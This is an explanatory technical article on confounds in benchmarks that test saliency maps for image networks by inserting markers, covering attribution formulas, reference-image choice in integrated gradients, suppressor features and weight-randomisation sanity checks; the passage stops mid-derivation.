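# Confounds in benchmarks that test saliency methods with inserted image markers

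## Saliency maps and the inserted-marker test

A saliency map scores each pixel of an image by how much it mattered to a model's output. The score of a pixel or region is called its attribution. Researchers use these maps for neural networks that classify images or find objects in them, because nobody can tell why a network made a prediction by looking at its millions of parameters.

People use the maps mostly to find out whether a model has learned something it shouldn't have. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) imagine a network that learns to detect cancer from the X-rays of a general hospital and a specialised cancer centre. The cancer centre sees far more cancer, and it prints a small timestamp in the top-left corner of its images, so a network could do well by detecting the timestamp. A good saliency map would highlight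 that corner, and a doctor who saw it would know not to trust the network.

A saliency map is useful only if it correctly shows which parts of an image the model relies on. To test this, researchers insert a visible marker, such as a timestamp, into images, train a model on them, and check whether the maps highlight the marker.

Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, ran a simple inserted-marker test. Their method, D-RISE, draws maps for object detectors, networks that put a box round each object in a photograph and name it. D-RISE hides random parts of the photograph, runs the detector on what is left, and gives high scores to regions that tend to be visible when the detector finds the same box and label. For the test, they took MS-COCO, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs, and put a blue circle at the top-left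 corner of each fire hydrant's box and a yellow circle at the top-right corner of each stop sign's box. They trained a common detector, YOLOv3, on the altered photographs and then moved the circles.

The detector had learned to rely at least partly on the circles. On ordinary test photographs without circles, its mean average precision (a standard accuracy measure for detectors) fell by a relative 10.96% for hydrants and 12.69% for stop signs, but did not fall for the other categories. A blue circle some distance from a hydrant could make the detector report a second hydrant in the background, and the D-RISE map for this false hydrant highlighted the circle. When Petsiuk and colleagues averaged the maps over all detections of a class, a bright spot appeared in the corner where the circle had been during training.

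This is decent evidence that D-RISE can find a planted marker, but it relies on visual inspection, which can be inconsistent. In one photograph, the detector mistook a real hydrant for a bottle. The paper's main text attributes this error to the hydrant's bottle-like top, while the figure caption attributes it to the blue circle. Measuring how much of the saliency map lay on the circle would have helped.

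The design also can't isolate the effect of a marker's colour on the map. If the maps had shown the yellow circle more strongly than the blue one, the reason could have been that yellow is brighter. But the yellow circle also sat at a different corner, belonged to a different class, and probably had sky behind it more often. The experiment used only two of the eight possible combinations of colour, corner and class. Petsiuk and colleagues wanted to know whether D-RISE would reveal a planted bias at all, and two combinations were enough for that.

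### Why researchers insert markers

In an ordinary photograph, nobody knows which pixels the model used, so there is no correct answer to compare a saliency map with. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) gives this as the reason evaluation has remained difficult. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) evaluated maps by eye. They inspected 200 random images to see whether the highlights fell on the object, and for images with two objects, they checked whether the maps for the two objects differed. They acknowledged that a scattered, noisy map might accurately show that the network uses scattered pixels.

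Several other kinds of test try to do without a known answer, and each has a hole in it:

- One can compare the map with a human-drawn outline of the object. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that this presumes a model that uses only the object and none of its surroundings. Their own maps suggest otherwise: the detector used the tap to find the sink.
- One can delete the highest-scoring pixels and watch the prediction. Zhou and colleagues object with a model that answers "yes" if either of two features is present. When both are present, deleting the first changes nothing, and the test wrongly counts that feature as useless.
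- One can delete features, retrain the model and measure the loss of accuracy. If the new model reaches the same accuracy with some other feature, the test rejects a map that was correct about the old model.

A marker gets round this because the experimenters know where it is and can arrange for it to matter. The procedure runs as follows.

1. Insert the marker (a watermark, tag, patch, box, shape or artificial lesion) and record which pixels it covers. These pixels form the marker mask.
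2. Link the marker to a class, by inserting it more often into images of that class.
3. Train a model on the altered images.
4. Draw maps for test images with each method under comparison.
5. Score each map by how well its high values match the marker mask.

Zhou and colleagues describe a dataset in which positive images carry a watermark at the top edge and negative images carry one at the bottom. A model may classify an image as negative because its top edge is empty. A saliency map that highlights the empty top edge is then correct, but it scores badly against a mask that covers only the watermark actually present. They therefore define the mask as all pixels that a marker could occupy in any class, and they criticise earlier benchmarks for using only the region altered for the class in question.

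### How the methods assign scores

The oldest of the methods in common use is the gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. There the size of the weight is a natural measure of the pixel's importance. A deep network has no such fixed weights, but close to any given image a linear model approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the class score. Let $S_c(I)$ be the score of class $c$ for image $I$, and let $k$ run over the colour channels red, green and blue. The map is

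$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ijk}} \right|$$

A pixel scores high if a tiny change to it would move the class score a lot.

Most of the other methods either modify this backward calculation or replace it by hiding parts of the image:

- SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of $n$ copies of the image, each with fresh random noise: $\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum M(x + \text{noise})$. Smilkov and colleagues introduced it because gradients fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to a person.
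- Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value.
- Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path of images that leads from a reference image, often all black, to the actual one. It answers a weakness of the plain gradient, which can be close to zero for an important feature once the class score has levelled off.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the class score and shares it out backwards, layer by layer, under fixed rules, until it reaches the pixels. Lapuschkin and colleagues used it in 2019 to find a photographer's watermark behind a network's recognition of horses. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, note that one variant, LRP-ε, amounts to gradient times input up to a scaling factor, if one ignores numerical stability.
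- Deconvolution, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), runs a network's activity backwards from a chosen unit to the pixels that excited it.
- Guided backpropagation comes from Springenberg and colleagues in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014). It is a gradient calculation that discards negative values on the way back.
- Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer, where the network holds a stack of coarse grids of activity. It weights each grid by its average gradient, adds the grids up and keeps the positive part, which gives a blurry map of regions.
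- Occlusion slides a square patch over the image and records how far the class score drops at each position.
- LIME cuts the image into small regions, hides random sets of them, fits a linear model to the network's answers, and uses the linear model's weights as scores.
- SHAP treats the features as players in a cooperative game and gives each its Shapley value: the average change in the output when that feature joins a group of others.

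Zhou and colleagues point out that a gradient measures how sensitive a model's output is to tiny changes in the input, while SHAP divides the output among the input features. They add that calling either result "importance" is a further claim that needs its own support. Two methods can therefore give the same marker very different scores even when both calculations are correct.

### Scoring a map against the mask

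Three formulas express the comparison as a number. In them, $s_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$, $D$ is the number of pixels in the image, and $W$ is the marker mask, which contains $|W|$ pixels.

Zhou and colleagues use the mask share, the fraction of total absolute attribution that falls inside the mask (they write it Attr%):

$$\text{mask share} = \frac{\sum_{i \in W} |s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{D} |s_i|}$$

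Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, use relative importance, the mean attribution inside the mask divided by the mean over the whole image:

$$\text{relative importance} = \frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i \in W} |s_i|}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} |s_i|} = \frac{\text{mask share}}{|W|/D}$$

Intersection over union compares two sets of pixels. Let $T$ be the pixels that the map marks as important, for example those above some threshold:

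$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|T \cap W|}{|T \cup W|}$$

Suppose a marker covers 1,000 of an image's 10,000 pixels, or 10%. If it receives 25% of the attribution, its mask share is 0.25 and its relative importance is 0.25 / 0.10 = 2.5, so the average marker pixel gets 2.5 times the attribution of the average pixel in the image. If $T$ is the set of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels and 400 of them lie on the marker, the union of $T$ and the marker holds 1,000 + 1,000 − 400 = 1,600 pixels, and the IoU is 400 / 1,600 = 0.25. The IoU equals the mask share here only by coincidence, because it depends on the threshold but does not depend on how high the scores above it are.

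Larger markers tend to raise the mask share but lower the maximum relative importance. A map of random scores has a mask share of about 0.10 for this marker and about 0.40 for one that covers 40% of the image, so methods seem to find larger markers better. Relative importance corrects for this, since a random map scores about 1 at any marker size. But a map that puts all its importance on the marker scores 10 if the marker covers 10% of the image and only 2 if it covers half. These effects distort comparisons between markers of different sizes, but not comparisons between methods on the same marker.

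A smaller confound comes from how the colour channels are combined. Simonyan and colleagues take the largest of a pixel's three channel scores, whereas Clark and colleagues average their absolute values. If a blue marker has attribution only in the blue channel, and a grey marker has that same attribution in each of the three channels, the two score equally under the maximum, but the blue marker gets a third of the grey one's score under the average.

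### Benchmark confounds

A benchmark confound is anything that raises or lowers a saliency method's score other than the model's use of the marker. The channel average just described would be a confound if someone used it to argue that a method finds grey markers better than blue ones.

Several papers also use "confounded" to describe training data in which a marker appears more often with one class, so that a model can use it to predict the class. Clark and colleagues use the word this way for a watermark on 80% of dog images and 20% of cat images, and they call the data balanced when half of each class carries the watermark. "Class-linked marker" is a clearer name for the 80/20 case. Experimenters create the class link on purpose, because without it the model could not use the marker to predict the class. A benchmark confound is introduced by accident and makes the comparison between methods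 unreliable. The circles on the hydrants and stop signs were class-linked markers, and the colour difference between them was a potential benchmark confound.

Four kinds of confound turn up again and again in experiments with markers.

The marker's colour and brightness matter because some saliency methods multiply the map by the image's pixel values. Smilkov and colleagues noted that if black has the value 0, such a map can never highlight a black pixel, even if the network recognises a black ball on a white background. The same method would therefore score higher on a benchmark with white markers than on one with black markers.

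Inserted markers tend to have sharp outlines, so an edge filter can pick out a crisp white tag on a smooth X-ray without using a model. If a saliency method behaves partly like an edge filter, finding the tag will raise its score regardless of what the network learned. Clark and colleagues warn that artificial lesions in medical images may inflate scores for this reason, and they ask for benchmarks whose markers blend into the background. A simpler precaution is to score a model-free comparator, such as the edge filter or the raw image, alongside the saliency methods. If a method scores no better than the comparator, the test gives little evidence that it reflects what the network learned.

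The surrounding image can change these scores even when the attribution on the marker stays the same, because the denominator includes attribution to the rest of the image. Suppose the marker in the example above receives 25 units of attribution and the rest of the image receives 75. In a busier photograph, the marker might still receive 25 units while the leaves and faces around it receive 225. The mask share would then fall from 25% to 10%, and relative importance would fall from 2.5 to 1, the value for a random map.

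The hardest confound to remove is uncertainty about whether the model used the marker. A marker linked to a class is useful to a model, but the model may not use it. In the X-ray case, as Zhou and colleagues say, the network might rely on genuine medical signs alone, and then a map should not highlight the timestamp. In one D-RISE photograph with a yellow circle, the detector found the real stop sign and also reported a false one. Only the map for the false sign highlighted the circle. Petsiuk and colleagues conclude that the detector recognised the real sign without help from the circle. They may well be right, since the detector lost only about an eighth of its precision on stop signs when the circles were removed. But for this photograph, the evidence about what the detector used is the map itself, which is what the experiment is testing. If the real sign's map were scored against the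 marker mask, it would fail even though it may be correct.

Because the experimenters insert the marker themselves, they can test directly whether the model uses it by running the model on the same image with and without the marker and checking whether the output changes. Zhou and colleagues recommend this comparison for any artefact known in advance. It shows whether the model uses the marker in most cases. The main exception is when the model detects the marker in order to ignore it, since the output can then stay the same even though the model has used the marker.

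### Suppressors

A suppressor is a feature that carries no information about the class by itself but helps a model remove noise from features that do. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyses an example small enough to check by hand, which can be pictured as an image with two pixels. Pixel 1 shows the object, with value +1 for one class and −1 for the other, plus some haze. Pixel 2 shows only the haze.

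| Class | Haze | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 1 − pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| +1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

Pixel 2 can't identify the class on its own, since it has the same values in both classes. Pixel 1 isn't enough either, because a value of 1 can mean the positive class without haze or the negative class with it. The difference between the two pixels always identifies the class, so the best linear model has weights 1 and −1. A gradient map shows the absolute values of these weights, so it gives half of all attribution to pixel 2, even though that pixel is unrelated to the class.

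Tests that delete features also rate pixel 2 as important, because deleting it makes the model worse. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) tested a range of methods, including LRP, LIME and SHAP, on artificial data and found that most could not tell suppressors from informative features. The activation pattern of Haufe and colleagues does give pixel 2 a score of zero, because it scores each feature of a linear model by its covariance with the model's output.

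Whether a highlighted suppressor counts as an error depends on what the map is for. Both papers on suppressors propose that a feature can be important only if it has a statistical association with the class, and by that standard the gradient map is wrong. But the model does use pixel 2, since raising it by 1 while pixel 1 stays the same lowers the output by 1. If the map should show what mattered to the output, it should highlight pixel 2. If it should help people find shortcuts such as the timestamp, highlighting pixel 2 leads them to investigate a feature that the model was right to use.

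The same thing can happen with inserted markers. Clark and colleagues point out that a good model may learn to subtract a translucent watermark that lies over an animal, even if the watermark appears equally often in both classes. A benchmark that requires a balanced watermark to stay dark in the saliency map therefore relies on the model ignoring it, which is hard to check. In the table, adding haze changes both pixels but not the output, and the model is just as accurate on the rows without haze. Similarly, comparing the model's answers with and without the watermark could show no difference even when the gradient on the watermark's pixels is large.

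## Bright and dark markers under integrated gradients

Gradient times input multiplies a gradient by a pixel's value, and integrated gradients multiplies a gradient by the difference between that value and a reference. Their scores therefore depend on a marker's colour as well as on what the model does with it.

For an image $x$ and a model whose output for the class is $f(x)$, gradient times input gives pixel $i$ the score

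$$a_i = x_i \times \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients, which also needs a reference image $x'$:

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i) \times \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the image $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ changes in a straight line from the reference to the actual image. The integral is the average gradient along that line, and the factor in front is the pixel's total change. Programs approximate the integral by averaging the gradient at 20 to 300 points.

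A model with a single input pixel shows why averaging the gradient helps. Its output equals the pixel's value up to 1 and stays at 1 after that. When the pixel's value is 2, the gradient is 0, even though the output has risen from 0 to 1. On the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the pixel's change of 2 gives 1, the rise in the output. For any network, the attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

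### Pixels that match the reference

If a pixel has the same value in the image and in the reference, the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero, and so is the attribution, however large the gradients are. With a black reference, every black pixel therefore gets zero attribution.

Suppose a model detects a black tag on a white background by subtracting the tag's brightness $m$ from the brightness $s$ of the area around it. With $m = 0$ and $s = 1$, the output is 1. Painting the tag white brings the output to 0, so the model uses the tag. With a black reference, integrated gradients gives the tag (0 − 0) × (−1) = 0 and the surrounding area (1 − 0) × 1 = 1. With a white reference, the tag gets (0 − 1) × (−1) = 1 and the surrounding area gets 0. Changing only the reference therefore moves the tag's mask share from 0% to 100%. Sundararajan and colleagues advise users to check that the model's output for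 the reference is near zero, but both references here give exactly zero.

The problem is worse when a marker's colour varies by class. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, trained a network on a version of the MNIST handwritten digits with a patch in the top-left corner of each image. The patch has the value $255 \times y/9$ for digit $y$, so it is white for a 9 and black for a 0. They removed the patch from the test images and confirmed that the network relied heavily on it. Integrated gradients with a black reference would have to give the patch zero attribution in every image of a 0. A benchmark could then rate the method as good at finding the marker for high digits and useless for the digit 0, even if the network used the patch in the same way for every digit.

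Gradient times input has the same problem at the value 0. Integrated gradients with an all-zero reference reduces to gradient times input when scaling the image by any factor $\alpha \geq 0$ scales the output by the same factor, so that $f(\alpha x) = \alpha f(x)$. Wang and colleagues credit this result to Hesse and colleagues. Differentiating both sides with respect to $x$ shows that the gradient is the same all along the path, so its average equals the gradient at the image. Networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, have this property if they contain no bias terms, the constants that most networks add at each layer. With bias terms the two maps can differ, but both still contain the factor $x_i$.

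LRP-ε reduces to gradient times input under a different condition. It shares the relevance $R_j$ of a unit among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon} R_j$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight between the units, $z_j$ is the total input of unit $j$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. An active ReLU unit passes on $z_j$ unchanged, so when $\varepsilon$ is close to zero, the $z_j$ cancel from layer to layer and leave the pixel's value times its gradient, with or without bias terms. LRP-ε has no adjustable reference, so a pixel with the value 0 always scores 0.

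### Same picture, different numbers

A model that weights all pixels equally shows how large the effect can be. Its output is $w$ times the sum of all pixel values. The marker covers 10% of the image and has the value 0.9, and the rest has the value 0.3. Inverting the stored values, so that 0 means white and 1 means black, changes the marker to 0.1 and the rest to 0.7. With inverted values, a model with weights of $-w$ and a suitable constant gives the same output as the original model for every picture. The table shows the absolute attributions and the relative importance.

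| Map | Marker pixel | Other pixel | Mean over the image | Relative importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, either encoding | $w$ | $w$ | $w$ | 1 |
| Gradient times input, original values | 0.9$w$ | 0.3$w$ | 0.1 × 0.9$w$ + 0.9 × 0.3$w$ = 0.36$w$ | 2.5 |
| Gradient times input, inverted values | 0.1$w$ | 0.7$w$ | 0.1 × 0.1$w$ + 0.9 × 0.7$w$ = 0.64$w$ | 0.16 |

The relative importance under gradient times input falls by a factor of 16, even though the picture and the decision are unchanged. Integrated gradients with an all-zero reference gives the same numbers, because the model is linear apart from its constant term. Inverting the values has the same effect as replacing a black reference with a white one. Experimenters have tried the same inversion on watermarked photographs of cats and dogs.

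A comparison that doesn't use the model would expose the problem. The raw image, treated as a saliency map, also scores 2.5 and 0.16 because the weight $w$ cancels out. The score measures the marker's brightness relative to the picture and contains no information about the model.

For many image networks, preprocessing subtracts the training images' average pixel value $\mu$ and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, usually for each colour channel separately, so a value of zero means the average colour. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the average image is a uniform grey for ImageNet, the labelled photographs on which most of these networks train. Dividing by $\sigma$ has no effect on gradient times input, because the pixel's value is divided by $\sigma$ and the gradient is multiplied by it. The result is $(x_i - \mu)$ times the original gradient, which gives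 zero attribution to grey markers instead of black ones.

The next table gives the relative importance of a black, a grey and a white marker (values 0, 0.5 and 1 before preprocessing), again for the equal-weights model and a background of 0.3. The last row assumes an average of 0.5.

| What zero means | Black marker | Grey marker | White marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 1.56 | 2.70 |
| White | 1.37 | 0.74 | 0 |
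| Average grey | 2.17 | 0 | 2.17 |

The plain gradient would score 1 in every cell. After normalisation, inverting the stored values no longer matters, because the average inverts with them. But the marker colour that a benchmark penalises still depends on preprocessing. Two laboratories could insert the same grey tag, train equally good models and reach opposite conclusions about the same method, because only one of them subtracts the average. If a paper reports an "all-zero reference" without its preprocessing, readers can't tell which markers were at a disadvantage.

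### Dark objects in published maps

*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019) compared maps for Inception v4, a standard network trained on ImageNet. With a black reference and 200 points on the path, integrated gradients failed to highlight black pixels. Sturmfels and colleagues found the same with the same network, in a map for a killer whale that left out the black parts of the animal. Readers of their article can choose any other colour as the reference, and the pixels of that colour go dark instead. The two works come from the same research group, so they aren't independent replications.

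Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020) reached the same conclusion in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* with another ImageNet network, DenseNet121. With a zero reference, the maps mostly failed to highlight dark objects. Goh and colleagues describe this reference as a fully black image but also mention normalised inputs. Both descriptions can be right only if they set the reference to black before normalising, because a zero inserted afterwards would be grey.

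In medical images, the dark pixels can be the most important ones. Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, trained networks to tell melanoma from two kinds of benign skin lesion. They decided against a black reference because black is strongly associated with melanoma, so the difference between lesion and reference would be close to zero and the lesion would get almost no attribution. They used random references instead and published no map with a black one, so their argument rests on the formula alone. The same argument applies to artificial lesions that experimenters insert as markers, since a dark lesion would score badly with a black reference even if the model relied on nothing else.

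None of these demonstrations measures how much of a real network's use of dark pixels integrated gradients misses. With a black baseline, the method always gives a black pixel a score of zero. This is a serious omission only if the network used the pixel, and nobody knows whether Inception v4 recognises a killer whale by its black skin or its white patches. Experimenters could measure the omission with an inserted marker, because they can repaint it in several colours and train an otherwise identical model on each version.

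### Other references and what they cost

Every single-colour reference has this problem with its own colour, so most remedies use a reference that varies across the image. Sturmfels and colleagues describe one that is white where the image is dark and black where it is light. It is as far as possible from the actual image, so no pixel can match it. But this reference contains a lot of information about the original image, so it is a poor stand-in for missing information. It also gives more attribution to extreme colours. In a model that weights all pixels equally, a mid-grey marker would get half the attribution of a black or white one.

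A blurred copy of the image comes closer to what people mean by missing information, but blurring barely changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours, so that pixel gets little attribution. In a large flat marker of any colour, the outline would score high and the middle close to zero. Blurring thus replaces a colour confound with one that depends on edges and marker size. Wang and colleagues describe a variant, BlurIG, which follows a path of less and less blurred copies, so the user doesn't need to choose a reference. The path still starts from an image in which every pixel has the picture's mean value.

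The reference can also be random noise. A noise pixel can match the image by chance, which leaves specks in the map, so one averages over several noise images. To measure the benefit, Goh and colleagues replaced the 30 highest-scoring squares in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with random noise, one after another, and recorded how fast the model's output fell. On this score, where lower is better, DenseNet121 got 23.63 with a zero reference, 21.51 with one noise image and 21.43 with twenty. Most of the gain came from the first noise image, but the map it produced was rougher than the zero-reference map until more noise images were added. Goh and colleagues point out that the network was never trained on images of pure noise either, so a prediction measured from noise may be no more meaningful than one measured from black.

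Goh and colleagues' own method, SmoothTaylor, adds Gaussian noise to the image and uses the results as references. The difference between image and reference is then the noise itself, which doesn't depend on the pixel's colour. However, the noise scale needs tuning. With 100 references, a scale of 0.5 gave a score of 21.25 (lower is better), but scales of 0.0001 and 2 gave 23.45 and 23.54, hardly better than a zero reference. Choosing the scale separately for each photograph lowered the score to 19.55, but they chose it by minimising that same score, so this figure probably overstates the method's performance. The method also has a problem in principle, because for a linear model, positive and negative noise cancel as the number of references grows, and the whole map approaches zero.

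Expected gradients, the method of Erion and colleagues, uses the training images as references:

$$a_i = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i) \times \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

The program draws a training image $x'$ from the data $D$ and a random point $\alpha$ on the path, computes one gradient there, and averages over many draws. Erion and colleagues found that attributions settled after 100 to 200 references, but they measured this on artificial data with 60 features, not images. Sturmfels and colleagues observed that expected gradients converges more slowly than integrated gradients with the same number of samples. According to *Local path integration for attribution* (2023), expected gradients often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background. This would lower the mask share in a marker benchmark.

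Averaging over references weakens the colour confound but doesn't always remove it. For a linear model with weights $w_i$, the formula gives pixel $i$ a score of $w_i(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$, where $\bar{x}_i$ is the pixel's average value in the training images. A pixel that matches this average still scores zero. Deep networks aren't linear, so the terms from different references needn't cancel exactly, but a grey marker may still be at a disadvantage.

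References drawn from the training images in a marker experiment can contain the marker too. If half of the training images carry a tag in the same corner, half of the references match the tag and contribute nothing to its score. In a linear model, the tag then gets half the attribution it would get from untagged references. A more common marker would score lower still, even if the model used it just as much. Experimenters can avoid this by drawing references only from images without the marker.

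*Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) does something similar for microscope slides of tissue, taking the references for a slide with a tumour from slides without one. It rejects a vector of zeros because this may carry an unintended meaning for the network, and the dataset mean because it often favours the dominant class. If a marker is linked to one class, references from the opposite class would rarely contain it. But they would also differ from the image in everything else that separates the classes, and those differences would receive attribution too.

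Wang and colleagues also mention using a pair of references, one black and one white. How well this works depends on how the two maps are combined. In a linear model, averaging the signed scores gives $w_i(x_i - 0.5)$, so mid-grey pixels score zero. Averaging the absolute scores gives $|w_i|/2$ for every colour, which removes the confound completely, but it takes twice the computation of a single reference, and the scores no longer add up to a change in the model's output.

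*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) splits integrated gradients into two factors, the difference between image and reference and the accumulated gradients. The simplest remedy is for a benchmark to score only the accumulated gradients, since the other factor causes the problem. In the equal-weights example, the accumulated gradients give a relative importance of 1 for any marker colour. However, the reference still determines where the path starts, and this remedy also loses completeness.

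The choice of reference can determine which method scores best. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested three methods on 500 ImageNet photographs with the network ResNet18. Guided integrated gradients replaces the straight path with one that avoids steep gradients, and spectral integrated gradients, the paper's own method, adds coarse detail before fine detail. The paper scored the methods with a measure called DiffID, where higher is better.

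| Method | Zero reference | Mean colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.1564 | 0.2720 | 0.3036 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.2540 | 0.3320 | 0.2884 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.3453 | 0.3247 | 0.3138 |

With a zero reference, the new method scores more than twice as high as integrated gradients. With a blurred copy of the image, its lead shrinks to 0.01, and with the mean colour, guided integrated gradients comes first. The paper emphasises that its method depends least on the reference, which is an advantage for users. But anyone who tested only the default zero reference would greatly overestimate how much the new path improves on the old one.

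Such tests don't identify a best reference, because their results also depend on what replaces the removed pixels. Sturmfels and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring pixels from 1,000 photographs. References drawn from the training data or from uniform noise did better than most others, but a blurred reference did equally well when pixels were deleted by blurring them. They suspected that noise references might likewise do better when noise replaces the deleted pixels. If so, the gain that Goh and colleagues measured for noise references may come partly from replacing the squares with noise.

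### Whether zero is the right answer

Sundararajan and colleagues would not call the missing black pixels an error. When people blame an event on a cause, they compare what happened with what would have happened without the cause. The reference image represents the absence of the cause, and Sundararajan and colleagues consider a black image a natural choice because it contains no objects. If black means that nothing is there, a black pixel should get no credit.

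On this view, all three numbers in the equal-weights example are correct. Compared with a black picture, each marker pixel added 0.9$w$ to the output and each other pixel added 0.3$w$, which gives a relative importance of 2.5. Compared with a white picture, the marker pixels made less difference than the others, which gives 0.16. The plain gradient measures sensitivity, which is equal for all pixels here, so it gives 1. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) counts the explicit reference as an advantage because it makes clear which question the user is asking. The paper also says that choosing a reference is difficult and that an average state may never occur in reality.

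This is a good defence of integrated gradients, but it doesn't justify a benchmark that treats the marker mask as the correct answer. Such a benchmark tests whether the map reveals the marker, so the reference has to be an image without the marker. A black image works as the reference for a white marker, but it has the same colour as a black tag, so integrated gradients gives the tag's pixels no importance. Sturmfels and colleagues illustrate this with a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. For a patient with a reading of 0, a reference of 0 gives blood sugar no importance, although such a reading would be fatal.

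The same photograph without the marker is a reference that fits the experimenters' question exactly. Every pixel outside the marker then matches the reference and scores zero, and by completeness the scores of the marker's pixels add up to the whole change in output that the marker caused. The mask share is therefore 100% for any model that responds to the marker at all. Since integrated gradients cannot fail this test, a perfect score is no evidence that it would find a marker whose position nobody knew.

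## Edges in the maps of networks with random weights

Some saliency methods draw nearly the same map whatever the network has learned, and that map mostly follows the edges in the image. Such a method would score well in a marker benchmark if the marker had a sharp outline. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) exposed this problem without using markers, by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers and measuring how much each method's maps changed. The weights hold everything a network has learned, so a map that stays the same when they are randomized can't show whether the network learned to rely on a marker such as a timestamp.

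### The two randomisation tests

In the first test, Adebayo and colleagues gave the output layer new random weights and drew the maps again, then did the same to each lower layer in turn until no trained weights were left. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others intact.

In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7. They trained each network until its predictions matched the shuffled labels for more than 95% of the training images. Such a network has memorised those images and does no better than guessing on new ones. The researchers compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

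They used four measures of similarity. The first two are Spearman rank correlations, one of signed attributions and one of their absolute values, which measure how similarly two maps rank the pixels. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares averages, variances and covariances in small windows of the two maps. The fourth correlates histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions of the edges in each part of a map.

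| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changed | Map changed |
| Grad-CAM | Map changed | Map changed and became more disconnected |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Signs changed, but the object stayed visible | Signs changed, but the object stayed visible |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but most of the digit still scored positive |

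Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, also failed the first test. In one example, guided backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps of an X-ray for a network trained to estimate a child's age from images of bones and for the same network with random weights.

For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the rank correlation between signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, while maps of absolute values stayed similar for much longer. Mask share and relative importance both use absolute values, so marker benchmarks score the version of these maps that changed less.

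Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on the measure. On Inception v3, its SSIM stayed about as high as guided backpropagation's, although Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM as passing and guided backpropagation as failing. SmoothGrad's maps changed a lot too, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that they became noisy edge maps instead of pure noise.

### How guided backpropagation redraws the image

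Deconvolution and guided backpropagation differ from the gradient in how they treat ReLU units in the backward pass. Let $y$ be a unit's input in the forward pass, and $R$ the signal that reaches it from the layer above in the backward pass. The gradient blocks $R$ if $y$ is negative, because the unit was then inactive. Deconvolution ignores $y$ and blocks $R$ if $R$ is negative. Guided backpropagation blocks $R$ if either $y$ or $R$ is negative.

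| $y$ | $R$ | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) works out what these rules do in a network with random weights. Its simplest network has one layer of small filters, a ReLU unit for each filter at each position, and an output layer.

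1. A filter with weights $w$ is active at an image patch $y$ only if $w \cdot y > 0$, which means that its weights resemble the patch at least slightly.
2. Each filter on its own looks like noise, but the noise averages out over many active filters and leaves the patch. If the weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $c$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[w \cdot \mathbf{1}(w \cdot y > 0)\right] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \cdot \frac{y}{\|y\|}$$

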